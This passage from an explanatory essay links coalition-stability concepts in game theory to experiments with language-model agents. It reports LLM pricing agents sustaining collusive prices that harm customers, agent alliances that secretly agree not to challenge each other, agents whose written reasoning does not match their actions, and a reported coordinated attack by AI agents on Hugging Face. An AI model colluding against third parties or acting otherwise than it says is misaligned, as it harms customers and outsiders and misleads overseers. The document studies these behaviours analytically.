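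- Bernheim and Ray let players resist a tempting alternative if that alternative is itself open to a similar objection, perhaps through a chain of further alternatives. By Farrell and Maskin's account, at least one set of agreements always passes this test.

The equal cartel with the one-round punishment passes both versions of the test. Joint profit is at its maximum of 36 in every round, even during punishment, so no alternative can be better for both firms. Competition fails the strong version because the cartel is better for both. Farrell and Maskin show that for patient firms in a Cournot duopoly, every strongly renegotiation-proof agreement keeps joint profit at its maximum. In this market, that means 6 units at a price of 6 in every round, so the strong version rules out any agreement that would give consumers a lower price.

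*A note on "Renegotiation in repeated games"* (Günther, Kuzmics and Salomon, 2019) gives a counterexample to one step in the proof of the general theorem, and a correct proof under slightly more demanding conditions. The one-round punishment doesn't rely on the theorem, because each incentive in it can be checked directly.

The duopoly is not a special case. Evans and Maskin (1989) prove in *Efficient Renegotiation-Proof Equilibria in Repeated Games* that almost every finite two-player game, when patient players repeat it forever, has a weakly renegotiation-proof equilibrium that is efficient for the players. People outside the game therefore can't expect renegotiation to break up an agreement between two patient agents.

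The possibility of renegotiation limits collusion more in some markets. When firms set prices and the cheaper one serves everybody, it is hard to reward the victim of cheating, because the cheat can undercut whatever price the victim charges and take nearly the same profit. Farrell and Maskin find that if punishments use fixed prices, only the zero-profit outcome is weakly renegotiation-proof. If the victim randomises its price, however, the cheat doesn't know what to undercut, and the firms can share the full monopoly profit as long as each gets more than about 32% of it. *A note on renegotiation in repeated Bertrand duopolies* (Andersson and Wengström, 2007) shows that weak renegotiation-proofness also excludes no relevant outcome when prices move in discrete steps, as real prices do.

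Having more firms is a better safeguard. *Renegotiation in the repeated Cournot model* (2005) applies a partly symmetric version of the test to markets with many firms, and finds that with linear demand an equal monopoly can't be sustained at any discount factor with nine or more firms. A likely reason can be seen in this market, where nine firms in a cartel earn 4 each. While they punish a cheat, the other eight together must still earn at least 32, so they can produce at most 8 units, at a price of 4. But a cheat facing 8 units can produce 2 more, sell them at a price of 2 and earn 4, the same as in the cartel, so the punishment doesn't hurt it.

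This safeguard depends on renegotiation being the right test, which is doubtful with three or more players. Farrell and Maskin point out that smaller groups could then renegotiate among themselves, as in coalition-proof equilibrium, and that their own concepts don't account for this. Ray has the same reservation. If the nine firms can't reopen their agreement, the threat of permanent competition deters each from cheating once δ reaches about 0.74.

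### Counting consumers as players

An obvious fix is to add consumers to the game as a third player whose payoff is consumer surplus. Consumers are many small buyers, so they make no decision beyond buying at the market price. The game now has seven possible coalitions instead of three, and four of them include consumers.

The cartel still passes. Take the repeated game with the threat of permanent competition and δ at or above 9/17:

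| Coalition | Why it does not break the cartel |
|---|---|
| Either firm alone | Cheating costs the firm more later than it gains now |
| Both firms | They already get the maximum joint profit |
| Consumers alone | They cannot change output or price |
| Consumers and one firm | Consumers would gain, but the firm would lose |
| Consumers and both firms | Any rise in output helps consumers and lowers joint profit, so at least one firm would lose |

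Consumers lose 14 in every round and would join any coalition that ended the cartel. But a deviation counts only if every member of the deviating coalition gains, and no firm gains by helping consumers. Adding a player adds a possible coalition member, and any coalition that includes that player also needs its agreement.

Consumers can't stop the firms from colluding either. If the two firms are competing in every round and decide to form a cartel, they make up the deviating coalition. Consumers are outside it, so the firms don't need their agreement, and their loss doesn't count against the move.

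Requiring efficiency doesn't protect consumers from the cartel. Even when consumers are counted as a player, the cartel is weakly Pareto efficient, because no other outcome makes all three players better off. Competition is weakly efficient too. Profits and consumer surplus total 64 under competition and 54 under the cartel, but the coalition tests don't add payoffs across players. If consumers could pay the firms to produce more, a coalition of all three could use the extra 10 to compensate the firms, but such a payment is an incentive that fixed payoffs rule out.

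The result would change if consumers could make a choice in the game. Suppose a single large buyer replaced them and could choose its supplier. It could offer firm 1 its entire business, 8 units a round at a price of 4. Firm 1 would earn 32 instead of 18, the buyer's surplus would rise from 18 to 32, and together they would break the cartel. The game already included the buyer's payoff, but the new ability to choose a supplier protects the buyer by giving one firm a reason to defect.

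### The difference between the two harms

The consumer example generalizes. Adding a passive player, someone who has a payoff but no choice that affects anybody, to a game doesn't change which profiles pass the strong Nash test. If a coalition that includes the passive player can deviate so that all its members gain, the other members can make the same deviation without the passive player and gain just as much. The passive player alone can't change anyone's payoff, including its own.

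The same is true of coalition-proof equilibrium. If the passive player is left out of a coalition, there are fewer subgroups that might deviate from the coalition's plan and no new ones, so a self-enforcing deviation remains self-enforcing.

The size of the harm to outsiders therefore has no effect on either test, and no increase in that harm can make a stable agreement unstable. If the cartel cost consumers 1,400 a round instead of 14 while the firms' profits stayed the same, the same agreements would pass.

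Members can act on harm to themselves, so a strong Nash equilibrium always excludes it, and a coalition-proof equilibrium excludes it when the better outcome is self-enforcing. Neither test gives outsiders even a conditional guarantee. An agreement that harms them fails only when some coalition of the agents would gain by breaking it. In the duopoly, a firm gains 2.25 by cheating, and a δ of 1/2 is enough to remove that incentive. A definition that protects outsiders has to count their losses directly, as strong secure equilibrium does.

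The two harms can also call for opposite measures. Anything that helps agents keep their promises, such as repeated contact, quick detection of cheating or a reliable way to punish it, can raise each agent's payoff on the shared cluster from 1 to 3. The same measures can raise the price in the duopoly from 4 to 6.

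## Whether language-model agents sustain harmful agreements

In the repeated duopoly, two patient firms can sustain a cartel because each would lose by cheating. AI agents in simulated markets often charge high prices too, but an agent may instead do so because it never tries a lower price or because it misjudges the market. Customers pay the same in each case, but the high prices are a stable agreement of the kind the coalition tests describe only if each agent would lose by cheating.

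### High prices without orders to collude

Much of the research uses a market from *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, 2020). Two firms sell similar products that cost 1 to make, and each firm sets a price every period. The cheaper firm attracts more customers, but not all of them. Lee (2026), in *Who Leads and Who Collects*, puts the one-period Nash price at about 1.47 and the price that maximises joint profit at about 1.93. By the market's demand formula, each firm earns about 0.22 when both charge the first price and 0.34 when both charge the second.

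Calvano and colleagues let Q-learning programs set prices. The programs learn by trial and error which price brings the most long-run profit in each situation, and they experiment less as they learn. They settled on prices above the competitive level without communicating. According to Lee, when a rival cut its price, the programs also punished it and then returned to the high price, as members of a cartel would.

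These programs need long and costly training, and competitors can easily exploit them. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) replaced them with language models, which avoid the long training. They ran GPT-4 agents for 300 periods. Each agent saw all past prices and its own sales, but not the demand formula. They instructed each agent in plain language to maximise long-run profit, without mentioning collusion. The agents could not exchange messages.

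Prices quickly rose above the competitive level. Fish and colleagues compared two versions of the instructions. The first repeated the goal of long-run profit, and the second mentioned that a lower price can sell more units. Both led to high prices, but the first led to higher ones. Profits under the first version came close to the most the two firms could earn together, which they would earn at a price of about 1.93 in the units above.

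To find out why, the researchers reset some markets to an earlier point and replaced an agent's written reasoning with a passage about avoiding price wars. The agent then charged substantially more. Agents also tended to respond to a rival's low price by setting low prices for several periods, though this response weakened over time. The researchers read this as consistent with a scheme of rewards and punishments.

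Agents can also restrict competition by dividing a market. *Strategic Collusion of LLM Agents* reports a 2024 experiment in which two firms chose how much of two products to sell, and each withdrew from the product its rival could make more cheaply. But a firm at a large enough cost disadvantage would withdraw under competition too, so a divided market is not by itself evidence of an agreement.

### Forcing an agent to cheat

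The pattern in past prices can also arise without punishment. When a rival cuts its price, a firm that cares only about its current profit will usually cut too, because its own most profitable price is now lower. Tran and Yu (2026), in *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?*, calculate that in this market such a firm lowers its price by 0.29 to 0.44 times the rival's cut. They also reproduced Fish and colleagues' statistical pattern using an agent that considered only the current period and so had no reason to punish anyone.

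Tran and Yu therefore test how an agent would respond if its rival cheated. They copy a running market, including both agents' histories and notes, force one agent in the copy to cut its price for one period, and then let both agents continue. The two markets use the same random draws, so any later difference should come from the cut. Suppose both agents charge 1.81, and one is forced down to 1.63 in the copy. If the other agent charges 1.63 in the next period of the copy but still charges 1.81 in the original, it has matched the cut in full, which counts as a response of 1.

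Tran and Yu count a cartel as enforced if a rival responds to a price cut more strongly than a firm maximising its current profit would, and the cut is unprofitable for the firm that made it. They checked this test on agents they had told to punish cheating. In the pricing market, these agents responded to a cut with one 1.72 times as large, and the agent that cut first lost money.

Q-learning programs passed the test in the same market. When a rival cheated by cutting its price, they cut theirs by 1.3 times as much, and cheating lost money. This supports the original finding of Calvano and colleagues. In a simulated market for trading an asset, however, Q-learning programs reached a cartel-like outcome without enforcing it. They went 86% of the way from competition to a cartel by placing small orders, but did not react when a rival traded more aggressively. Cheating earned the rival an extra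 23% of one period's competitive profit. The programs had learned to avoid aggressive orders because random noise made those orders look bad during training.

### What agents learn from their training rivals

Tran and Yu then trained small language models by reinforcement learning, which makes actions that lead to higher rewards more likely. They trained Qwen3-0.6B against three kinds of rival and afterwards paired each trained agent with a copy of itself:

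| Rival in training | Price the two copies charge | Response to a 10% cut | Does the cut pay? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A copy of itself | About 1.50 | None | No clear gain or loss |
| A rival that copies the agent's last price | 2.00 | None | Yes |
| A rival that keeps undercutting | 2.00 | Full match | Not in four of nine runs |

An agent trained against its own copy learned to always charge half a unit above cost, which is close to the competitive price. An agent trained against a rival that copied its last price learned not to undercut, since the rival would match any cut. It never learned to punish price cuts because this rival never cut first.

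The third rival undercut the monopoly price in about half the periods, and only a costly price war would stop it, and only temporarily. The agent learned to match each cut rather than start a price war. Matching was profitable against this rival, and it also punished cheating when the agent faced a copy of itself.

In the last two rows of the table, both pairs charge 2.00 in nearly every period and earn about 1.5 times the competitive profit. A statistical analysis of past prices cannot distinguish the two pairs, because the prices hardly move. They differ in how they enforce the agreement, which can be observed only when an agent cheats.

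Even the pairs that punish do so weakly. An agent that matches cuts copies whatever its rival charged last. If agent 1 cuts its price for one period, agent 2 makes the same cut in the next, just as agent 1 copies agent 2's old price and goes back to 2.00. The demand formula gives agent 1's gain in the first period and its loss in the second, here as fractions of one period's competitive profit:

| Size of the cut | Gain while agent 1 is cheaper | Loss while agent 2 is cheaper |
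|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.23 | 0.21 |
| 10% | 0.39 | 0.43 |
| 20% | 0.42 | 0.85 |

In the experiments, price cuts of up to 5% were profitable, cuts of 20% lost money, and cuts of 10% were close to the threshold, so the count of four runs in nine that enforced the high price is fragile. Two of the four enforced it only narrowly, and in two of the other five, the copies undercut each other into a price war. Tran and Yu give a 95% confidence interval of 14% to 79% for the share of runs that enforce the high price. Among other models trained against the same rival, three of nine pairs enforced a high price.

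The agents failed to learn the price war because the model rarely tried it. In each run, it did so only 5 to 23 times in roughly 40,000 responses to a cheating rival, so training had almost nothing to reinforce. Q-learning programs try every price, and 49 of 50 learned the price war, though with 30 times as much experience. When Tran and Yu forced some price wars into the language model's training, it learned to wage them too, but in three of four runs it did so only in situations similar to the forced ones. The trained models had at most 4 billion parameters, and larger models or longer training might produce better enforcers.

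### Agents that follow a prompt

Most deployed language-model agents receive instructions but no special training for their market. Of the nine such pricing agents in the main comparison by Tran and Yu, only GPT-5.2 punished cheating. It matched a 10% price cut in full, whereas a firm maximising its current profit would have matched about 37% of it. But GPT-5.2 reached cartel-like prices in only two of eight sessions, and its average profit was not significantly above the competitive level.

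This conflicts with the report by Fish and colleagues that their main results hold for GPT-5.2 at the same reasoning setting. Tran and Yu used the same protocol but ran shorter sessions, which may explain part of the difference. Eight sessions are also too few to settle how often the model colludes.

Many of the other agents seem to respond more to the numbers in the prompt than to the market. Under Tran and Yu's own prompt, when all amounts were expressed in a currency unit one tenth as large, prices lay at a different point between the competitive and monopoly levels in six of seven set-ups. The change of unit should not have affected this, just as multiplying every payoff should not have changed cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma.

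The agents' written reasoning is a poor predictor of what they will do. GPT-5.2 mentioned price wars or retaliation in 46% of its responses, and other agents did so in up to 16%, but only GPT-5.2 retaliated. This is compatible with the experiment in which Fish and colleagues inserted reasoning about price wars, because an agent can keep its price high for fear of a war that its rival would never start.

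The test forces a price cut for only one period, so it could miss an agent that punishes only repeated or very large cuts. Tran and Yu also did not test GPT-4, the model used in the original experiment, so the agents in that experiment may have enforced their high prices.

### When a harmful outcome is not an equilibrium

An equilibrium test requires knowing what each agent would do after a deviation. In the pair that learned not to undercut, either agent could gain 0.39 of a period's competitive profit by cutting its price once, and the other would not respond. Their behaviour is therefore not a Nash equilibrium, so it cannot be a strong or coalition-proof one either. The price still stays at 2.00 because neither agent tries the profitable cut. Even the pairs that punish 10% cuts fail the Nash test, because smaller cuts are profitable.

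A more extreme case comes from Lee, who ran markets with four sellers, where the competitive price is 1.33 and the monopoly price is 2.05. In four of 20 markets in which every seller used a Gemini model, all four sellers stayed at 3.00, which happened to be their opening price. By the demand formula, a seller that alone cut its price to 2.00 would have earned about fourteen times as much in that period. Fear of a return to competition cannot explain why none did, because each seller was earning less than half the competitive profit. The agents nevertheless described the situation as a stable cooperative equilibrium.

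This outcome harms the sellers and their customers, and every coalition could profitably leave it. The coalition tests correctly classify it as unstable for players who pursue their payoffs. But real agents can still stay in it, so failing a stability test does not guarantee that a harmful outcome will end.

Enforcement also affects what could end high prices. In an enforced cartel, a seller that tries lower prices is punished, loses money and has reason to stop. Without punishment, the seller keeps its gain, and others may learn to lower their prices too. Making price cuts harder to detect could weaken an enforced cartel but would do little where nobody punishes them.

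### Markets with different agents

Most of these experiments pair an agent with its own copy, whereas real competitors may buy different systems. Keppo, Li and colleagues (2025), in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, varied the sellers in a repeated pricing game. Their agents used the open model DeepSeek-R1, with instructions that set how far ahead each should plan. "Patient" agents were to plan for the long run and "short-sighted" ones for the present:

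| Sellers | Average price above the competitive level |
|---|---|
| Two patient agents | 22% |
| Two short-sighted agents | About 0% |
| One patient and one short-sighted agent | 10% |
| Two agents with unequal access to past prices | 7% |
| A patient agent and a Q-learning program that keeps learning | 8% |
| A patient agent and a Q-learning program that has stopped learning | 2% |
| A larger and a smaller model, both patient | 21% |
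| Three patient agents | 36% |
| Four patient agents | 11% |
| Five patient agents | 3% |

The first four rows agree with the theory of repeated games, in which a cartel needs patient sellers that can detect cheating. But Keppo and colleagues measured only outcomes and say their experiments do not identify how the agents collude. An instruction to think about the present may make an agent charge less whether or not it expects punishment.

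Lee compared the cheapest model from each of four providers and ran 20 markets for every mixture of models. When all four sellers used the same model, Claude markets captured 79% of the extra profit available from a monopoly, Gemini markets 72% and DeepSeek markets 24%. GPT markets captured none, because most of them drifted to prices above the monopoly level and drove customers away.

Mixing models did not reliably reduce collusion. Mixed markets captured 31% of the extra monopoly profit on average, compared with 40% for single-model markets, but the difference was not statistically significant. Markets combining Gemini and DeepSeek reached 73%, well above the average for markets with only one of the two, while a market with one seller for each model reached only 2%. None of the seven differences for particular mixtures remains significant after correction for multiple comparisons. According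 to Lee, Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues (2026) also found that pairs from different providers collude about as much as pairs of the same model, though their experiment mainly concerned governance rules.

The two studies' findings on diversity therefore conflict if diversity is treated as a single property. In the first study, differences in patience, information or type of algorithm lowered prices, but differences in model size did not. In the second, the provider had no consistent effect. The findings also seem to conflict for markets with four sellers, where prices were only 11% above the competitive level in Keppo and colleagues' study but about 44% above it in Lee's Claude markets. The choice of model probably explains much of this gap, since prices in Lee's DeepSeek markets were only about 13% above the competitive level.

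Lee's records also suggest that sellers do little to punish undercutting once prices have settled. In the first 30 periods, Gemini and Claude sellers each lowered their price in response to a new undercut about half the time. After that, Gemini did so only 22% of the time and Claude 18%. These figures are weaker evidence than a test on copied markets, because Lee did not force the undercuts and they could be as small as one cent. But they fit the division of profit, since Gemini tended to hold the highest price while its partners priced a few cents lower and earned more. In an enforced cartel, a seller that keeps undercutting should expect punishment.

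How a company connects a model to its market also matters. In *How language model agents reshape price competition*, Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026) tested agents in a harsher market, where the cheapest seller gets all the customers. Agents that saw the full price history and set a new price every period kept prices high. Those that received only a summary and chose a spread of possible prices every 25 periods moved towards the competitive price. In further experiments with the original market, hiding the rival's prices or summarising the history had the largest effects of any single change, while the form of the answer made little difference. Results varied widely between runs, and each version was run only five times.

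Hiding prices from agents may lower the prices they set because cartel members cannot punish a cut they cannot see, as the theory predicts, or because agents that copy numbers from their prompts no longer have a price to copy. Bichler and colleagues and Keppo and colleagues both found lower prices when agents had less information, but neither result shows which explanation is right.

### Harm in teams and games

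Outside markets, there is no monopoly price to compare with, so researchers need other measures. In *COLOSSEUM*, Nakamura, Kumar and colleagues (2026) gave teams of language-model agents shared tasks such as transferring hospital patients, assigning software work and scheduling meetings. They measured how far each team's total reward fell short of the best possible. They also calculated each agent's *regret*, or how much more it could have earned by changing only its own action. The *coalition advantage* is the average regret of the agents outside a coalition minus the average regret of its members.

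Zero regret for every agent only means that the outcome is a Nash equilibrium, so regret is a poor measure of harm to outsiders. If a coalition takes all the useful resources, an agent left with no choices has zero regret, however badly it does. The consumers in the duopoly also have no choice to make, so they would have zero regret at any price.

When two agents could confer privately but had ordinary cooperative instructions, the coalition advantage rose for 11 of the 19 models studied. Any increase counted, so about half the models would show one by chance, and this result is weak evidence of a general tendency. When the two agents were instructed to maximise their own joint reward, the advantage rose for 15 models. Agents' actions often did not match their messages, and some agents planned to collude but then did not. The pricing experiments showed the same mismatch.

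A team's total can also be good even when some agents benefit more than others. In the hospital task, coalitions that included the agent controlling shared resources and pursued their own reward usually did better than the other agents, while the team's total stayed about the same as it was without them. Nakamura and colleagues studied single decisions, so their results do not show whether such a coalition would last.

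Zeng and Rudzicz (2026), in *Voluntary Collusion with Secret Tools in Competing LLM Agents*, followed alliances over repeated games. In *Liar's Bar*, four players bluff about their cards, and the next player can challenge a claim. In *Cleanup*, four players collect apples, which stop growing if nobody cleans a shared river. Two of the players could form an alliance, with either private conversation or shared strategic advice. The measure of equality in final scores is 1 if all players score the same and 0.25 if one of the four gets everything:

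| Game | No alliance | Alliance with conversation | Alliance with advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liar's Bar | 0.741 | 0.595 | 0.694 |
| Cleanup | 0.937 | 0.670 | 0.786 |

In Liar's Bar with conversation, members' average score rose from about 10 to 32 points per game, although they bluffed only slightly more often. Their rate of challenges fell from 98% to 31%, and about three quarters of their messages contained an agreement not to challenge each other. This looks more like a kept agreement than most of the evidence from pricing does. However, Zeng and Rudzicz did not force a member to betray its partner, so they cannot say whether the partner would have retaliated or whether betrayal would have benefited the betrayer. In the condition with advice, members were told not to challenge each other, so they may have held back only because they were following instructions. The games also used only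 small models and three random starting points.

Coordination also occurs outside controlled experiments. In August 2026 METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reported that a large group of OpenAI's agents had worked together in an attack on the AI company Hugging Face. One cannot derive a payoff table from such an incident without knowing what each agent was trying to achieve and what it would have gained by refusing to take part. The record of events could fit a case in which all the agents wanted the same result, so none had a reason to defect and no enforcement was needed. It could also fit a case in which each agent was pursuing its own success, and some may have taken part only because they expected the others to do so.

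## Definitions and checks that count harm explicitly

Hugging Face was not part of any agreement among its attackers, so neither strong Nash equilibrium nor coalition-proofness would count its losses. Designers of security protocols face the same problem, because the victim of a fraud seldom belongs to the group that commits it. Computer scientists have therefore developed tests that can reject an agreement because a deviating coalition would harm someone outside it.

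### Strong secure equilibrium

Brice, Raskin and colleagues (2024), in *Pessimism of the Will, Optimism of the Intellect*, assume that agents are malicious but rational. Such agents harm others whenever this costs them nothing, but never at their own expense. A coalition C has a *harmful deviation* from a profile s if its members have new strategies t such that

uᵢ(t, r) ≥ uᵢ(s) for every member i of C, and uⱼ(t, r) < uⱼ(s) for some agent j outside C,

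where r again stands for the unchanged strategies of everyone outside the coalition. A *strong secure equilibrium* is a profile from which no coalition has a harmful deviation. In other words, no coalition can harm an outsider without making one of its own members worse off.

The members don't need to gain anything, so the test detects harm done purely out of spite, which strong Nash equilibrium does not rule out. The test does not, however, detect gains that harm nobody. If an agent leaves a spare machine idle when it could run its own jobs there, the profile is not even a Nash equilibrium, but it can still be strong secure.

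In the prisoner's dilemma, mutual defection is the only strong secure equilibrium. Mutual cooperation fails the test because agent 1 can defect, which raises its own payoff from 3 to 5 and cuts the other's from 3 to 0. Mutual defection passes, even though it is bad for both agents, because the test only protects agents outside a coalition. An agent that switches alone lowers its own payoff, and if both switch, the coalition includes every agent, so there is no outsider to harm.

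### An exchange without a trusted third party

Brice and colleagues designed the concept for fair exchange. If Alice and Bob want to swap digital items, whoever sends first may get nothing back. The usual remedy is a trusted third party with the power to make both sides deliver. An earlier impossibility result shows that without one, no protocol can guarantee fairness regardless of what the agents do. Brice and colleagues require their protocols to be fair only if the agents don't act against their own interests.

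Each agent has a *wronging condition*, the set of outcomes it cannot accept, and is wronged if one of them occurs. An *attack* is a deviation by a coalition that wrongs somebody outside it and none of its own members. A protocol is *safe* if it has no attacks and wrongs nobody when all the agents follow it. Suppose an agent's payoff is 0 if it is wronged and 1 otherwise. Brice and colleagues prove that a protocol is safe exactly when every way of following it is a strong secure equilibrium that gives every agent a payoff of 1. Since 1 is the highest possible payoff, no coalition can gain by deviating, so these equilibria are also strong Nash equilibria.

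In the main example, three agents, Alice, Bob and Charlie, each have an endless supply of items to send to the other two, and they take turns as the intermediary. When Alice and Bob trade, Charlie passes their items on. If an agent breaks the rules, the others stop trading with it. An agent is wronged if it sends an item and never gets one back, or if its trade ends even though it has cheated nobody.

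Suppose Charlie gives Bob's item to Alice and never delivers Alice's item to Bob. Alice now has an item for nothing, so she is satisfied under her wronging condition, even though Bob will never trade with her again. Bob also stops trading with Charlie, who is wronged because she has lost half her trade without cheating anyone for her own benefit. The alliance can harm Bob only by harming Charlie, so a rational Charlie refuses to help.

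If Bob sent items to both partners at once, Alice and Charlie could each keep one without giving anything in return, and neither would be wronged under the definition. Taking turns prevents this because Bob stops trading after a single loss.

The threat of losing future business also sustained the cartel in the repeated duopoly. It protects Bob because he can withhold something Charlie wants, an option the consumers in the duopoly did not have.

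### How hard it is to check a protocol

To check a protocol, Brice and colleagues combine the rules of the game and the protocol's instructions into one graph, then search it for two paths. On the first path, everyone follows the protocol. The second path branches off when a member of some coalition disobeys, and only members of that coalition disobey later. If no member does worse on the second path but some outsider does, the pair describes a harmful deviation.

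The difficulty depends on how the protocol and the goals are written down:

| Question | Simpler goals | More complex goals |
|---|---|---|
| Is this protocol safe, given one description of the whole? | coNP-complete | PSPACE-complete |
| Is it safe, given a separate description for each agent? | PSPACE-complete | PSPACE-complete |
| Does any strong secure equilibrium with given payoffs exist? | PSPACE-complete | EXPTIME-complete |

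The simpler goals depend only on which situations recur forever, while the more complex ones can depend on the order of events. A problem is in coNP if a computer can quickly check a proof of any "no" answer, and here that proof is the attack. PSPACE problems need only polynomial memory but may take exponential time, and EXPTIME-complete problems are known to take exponential time in the worst case. *Equilibria in Multiplayer Graph Games* (Brice, 2025) gives the same two results for existence when the payoffs need only lie within chosen limits.

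For a fixed number of agents, checking time grows only polynomially with the size of the game and the protocol. But the bound for the easiest case contains a factor of 4ⁿ for n agents, because the algorithm goes through combinations of payoffs and coalitions. The factor is 256 for four agents and about 10¹² for twenty.

Brice and colleagues also treat the network that carries the agents' messages as an additional player, one that cannot be harmed and may help any attacker. They assume that the network eventually delivers every message. They also assume that attackers know everything, because a protocol that relies on secrecy makes a successful attack unlikely but not impossible.

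### Resilience and immunity

Strong secure equilibrium assumes that attackers protect their own payoffs. A faulty agent may not, and neither may a language model that misreads its instructions. Abraham, Dolev, Gonen and Halpern addressed this in 2006 by separating what deviators can gain from what everyone else can lose. Brenguier (2016), in *Robust Equilibria in Mean-Payoff Games*, gives the definitions as follows:

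- A profile is *k-resilient* if no coalition of k agents can raise the payoff of even one of its members.
- A profile is *t-immune* if no coalition of t agents can lower the payoff of anyone outside it, whatever its members do and whatever it costs them.

A profile with both properties is a *(k, t)-robust equilibrium*. A looser version of immunity lets outsiders lose up to a chosen amount r.

Brenguier illustrates resilience and immunity with a file server that has room for two connections. In one design, the server checks the second connection only if the first is empty. A client can then reconnect as soon as its file arrives and take the first place again, while the other client gets nothing. This design is neither 1-resilient nor 1-immune. In a more promising design, the server serves both places in turn and refuses a second connection from the same address.

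Resilience is more demanding than strong Nash equilibrium, because one member's gain is enough to break an agreement even if the others lose. A 2-resilient profile would have to give both agents 5 in the prisoner's dilemma, the most either can get, and give each firm the whole monopoly profit of 36 in the duopoly. Neither game has such a profile. With k = 1, resilience is the ordinary Nash test, which the cartel passes once the firms are patient enough.

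Immunity counts outsiders' losses, but it measures them from the agreement in force. One example is the one-shot duopoly with consumers as a third player who cannot act. Under competition, a single firm that stops producing cuts consumer surplus from 32 to 8, a loss of 24. Under the cartel, the same move cuts it by only 13.5. The largest loss a single firm can cause under the cartel is 18, which falls on its rival when the firm overproduces. The smallest r that makes competition immune to one deviator is therefore 24, compared with 18 for the cartel. The cartel looks safer because consumers already have less surplus under it.

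These properties are also hard to check. Brenguier shows that deciding whether a robust equilibrium exists is PSPACE-complete if players care about their long-run average payoff and don't randomise. If they can randomise and remember the past, no algorithm can decide in general whether one exists, even for three players.

### The duopoly with consumers as a player

Strong secure equilibrium has a similar difficulty. Brice and colleagues apply it to protocols, and the duopoly calculation below is not theirs. Consumers are again a third player without moves, the firms play once, and Q is the firms' total output. Their joint profit, Q(12 − Q), is highest at 6 units.

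If total output Q is above 6, the two firms can cut it to 6 and keep their shares the same. Joint profit rises, so neither firm loses, but consumers are worse off. The move from competition to the cartel is one such deviation.

If Q is above zero but no more than 6, the firms cannot harm consumers by cutting total output further without lowering their joint profit. But one firm can gain by harming the other. Whenever a firm is selling something, its rival gains by producing slightly more, which lowers the price and reduces the first firm's profit. The cartel fails because a firm that raises its output from 3 to 4.5 gains 2.25, while its rival loses 4.5.

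The only remaining candidate, zero output, passes because profits and consumer surplus are all zero and cannot fall further. The market's only strong secure equilibrium is therefore the worst outcome for all three players.

If the firms meet repeatedly, the cartel passes the test, even though it exploits consumers and the test is meant to protect outsiders. When permanent competition follows cheating and δ is above 9/17, a firm that cheats loses overall, so it cannot harm its rival without also harming itself. The firms also cannot jointly take more from consumers, because any change in total output would reduce their joint profit. The cartel is therefore a strong secure equilibrium as well as a strong Nash equilibrium. Competition in every round is neither, because moving to the cartel benefits both firms and harms consumers.

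This happens because a deviation counts as harmful only if it makes things worse than the agreement does, and the cartel agreement already harms consumers. Wronging conditions avoid the problem by setting a fixed standard. Suppose consumers are wronged if their surplus falls below 32 a round, and a firm is wronged if it earns less than 16. The cartel is then unsafe because it wrongs consumers even if both firms follow it. Competition wrongs nobody, but it is also unsafe because the firms can switch to the cartel and earn 18 each. They could do the same under any other agreement, so no agreement in this market is safe.

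That verdict is correct, but it depends on the figure of 32. Somebody has to decide what outsiders are entitled to, because that can't be derived from the payoff table.

### Checking a property across stable outcomes

The operator can also set a standard for outsiders as a separate requirement and check it against the agents' likely behaviour. *Cooperative Concurrent Games* (Gutierrez, Kowara and colleagues, 2023) describes this approach, called *rational verification*. The agents are players in a system with finitely many states. In each round, all agents choose actions at the same time, and their choices determine the next state. Each agent has a goal written in *temporal logic*, a formal language for statements about time such as "every job I submit eventually runs".

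The operator writes a safety property in the same language, for example "the price never rises above 4". People affected by the outcome don't have to be players, because the property can describe their interests directly.

*Model checking*, a standard way of verifying software, tests whether a property holds in every possible run of the system. Hardly any market would pass, since firms can always set a high price. Rational verification considers only the runs that stable strategy profiles produce, and it can check whether the property holds in at least one of them or in all of them. If the property holds in at least one, a safe agreement could last. An operator who cannot choose the agreement needs the property to hold in all of them to rule out harm.

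That answer is uninformative when no such equilibrium exists. The prisoner's dilemma, for example, has no strong Nash equilibrium, so every property trivially holds in all of its strong Nash equilibria. Games with temporal-logic goals may have no ordinary Nash equilibrium either. Brice addresses a related problem, in which a fixed strategy must guarantee a property against all rational responses. Because a fully rational response may not exist, Brice proposes requiring the property to hold against every response that is as rational as possible.

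Rational verification also depends on the agents pursuing the goals in the model. It would have left out the behaviour of the four Gemini sellers that stayed at a price of 3.00, because that behaviour was not an equilibrium. Ordinary model checking would have included it.

### The core

Gutierrez and colleagues extend rational verification to agents that can make binding agreements. They use the *core*, the set of outcomes from which no coalition can guarantee all its members an improvement however the others respond. Strong Nash equilibrium assumes that the others do not respond. A deviation that succeeds against every response also succeeds if nobody responds, so every strong Nash equilibrium is in the core, but some outcomes in the core are not strong Nash equilibria.

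In the prisoner's dilemma, mutual cooperation is the only one of the four pure profiles in the core, and it is also the best for the two agents together. Neither agent can guarantee itself a gain by defecting, because the other may defect too, which would leave the first with 1 instead of 3. The pair cannot improve on 3 each. Mutual defection is not in the core, because both agents can switch to cooperation together and nobody is left to respond. A profile in which only one agent defects is not in the core either, because the other agent gets 0 and can guarantee itself at least 1 by defecting too.

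*Characterising and Verifying the Core in Concurrent Multi-Player Mean-Payoff Games* (Gutierrez, Lin and colleagues, 2023) likewise observes that players who can make binding agreements avoid mutual defection, but it assumes that a means of binding them exists. On the shared cluster, somebody would have to provide one, such as a contract that the scheduler enforces.

Without such a contract, the reasoning still holds if the agents can detect a deviation and respond before the deviator benefits, as they can when they interact repeatedly and value later rounds. It fails for two agents that submit their jobs at the same moment and never interact again.

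When each agent's goal is either met or not met, the core is never empty. If a profile is not in the core, some coalition of agents with unmet goals can guarantee that all its members succeed, whatever the others do. Once they adopt the strategies that guarantee this and keep them, their goals stay met. If the new profile is not in the core either, another coalition of agents with unmet goals can do the same, and it contains nobody from the first. Each step permanently secures at least one more agent's goal, so the process reaches a profile in the core after at most n steps for n agents.

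With numerical payoffs, an agent that has already gained may still want more, so the argument no longer holds. The core is never empty for one or two players but can be empty for three. In Gutierrez and colleagues' counterexample, the three main outcomes have the same payoffs as the matches between the data-cache agents A, B and C. At each of these outcomes, two players can force a move that benefits them both.

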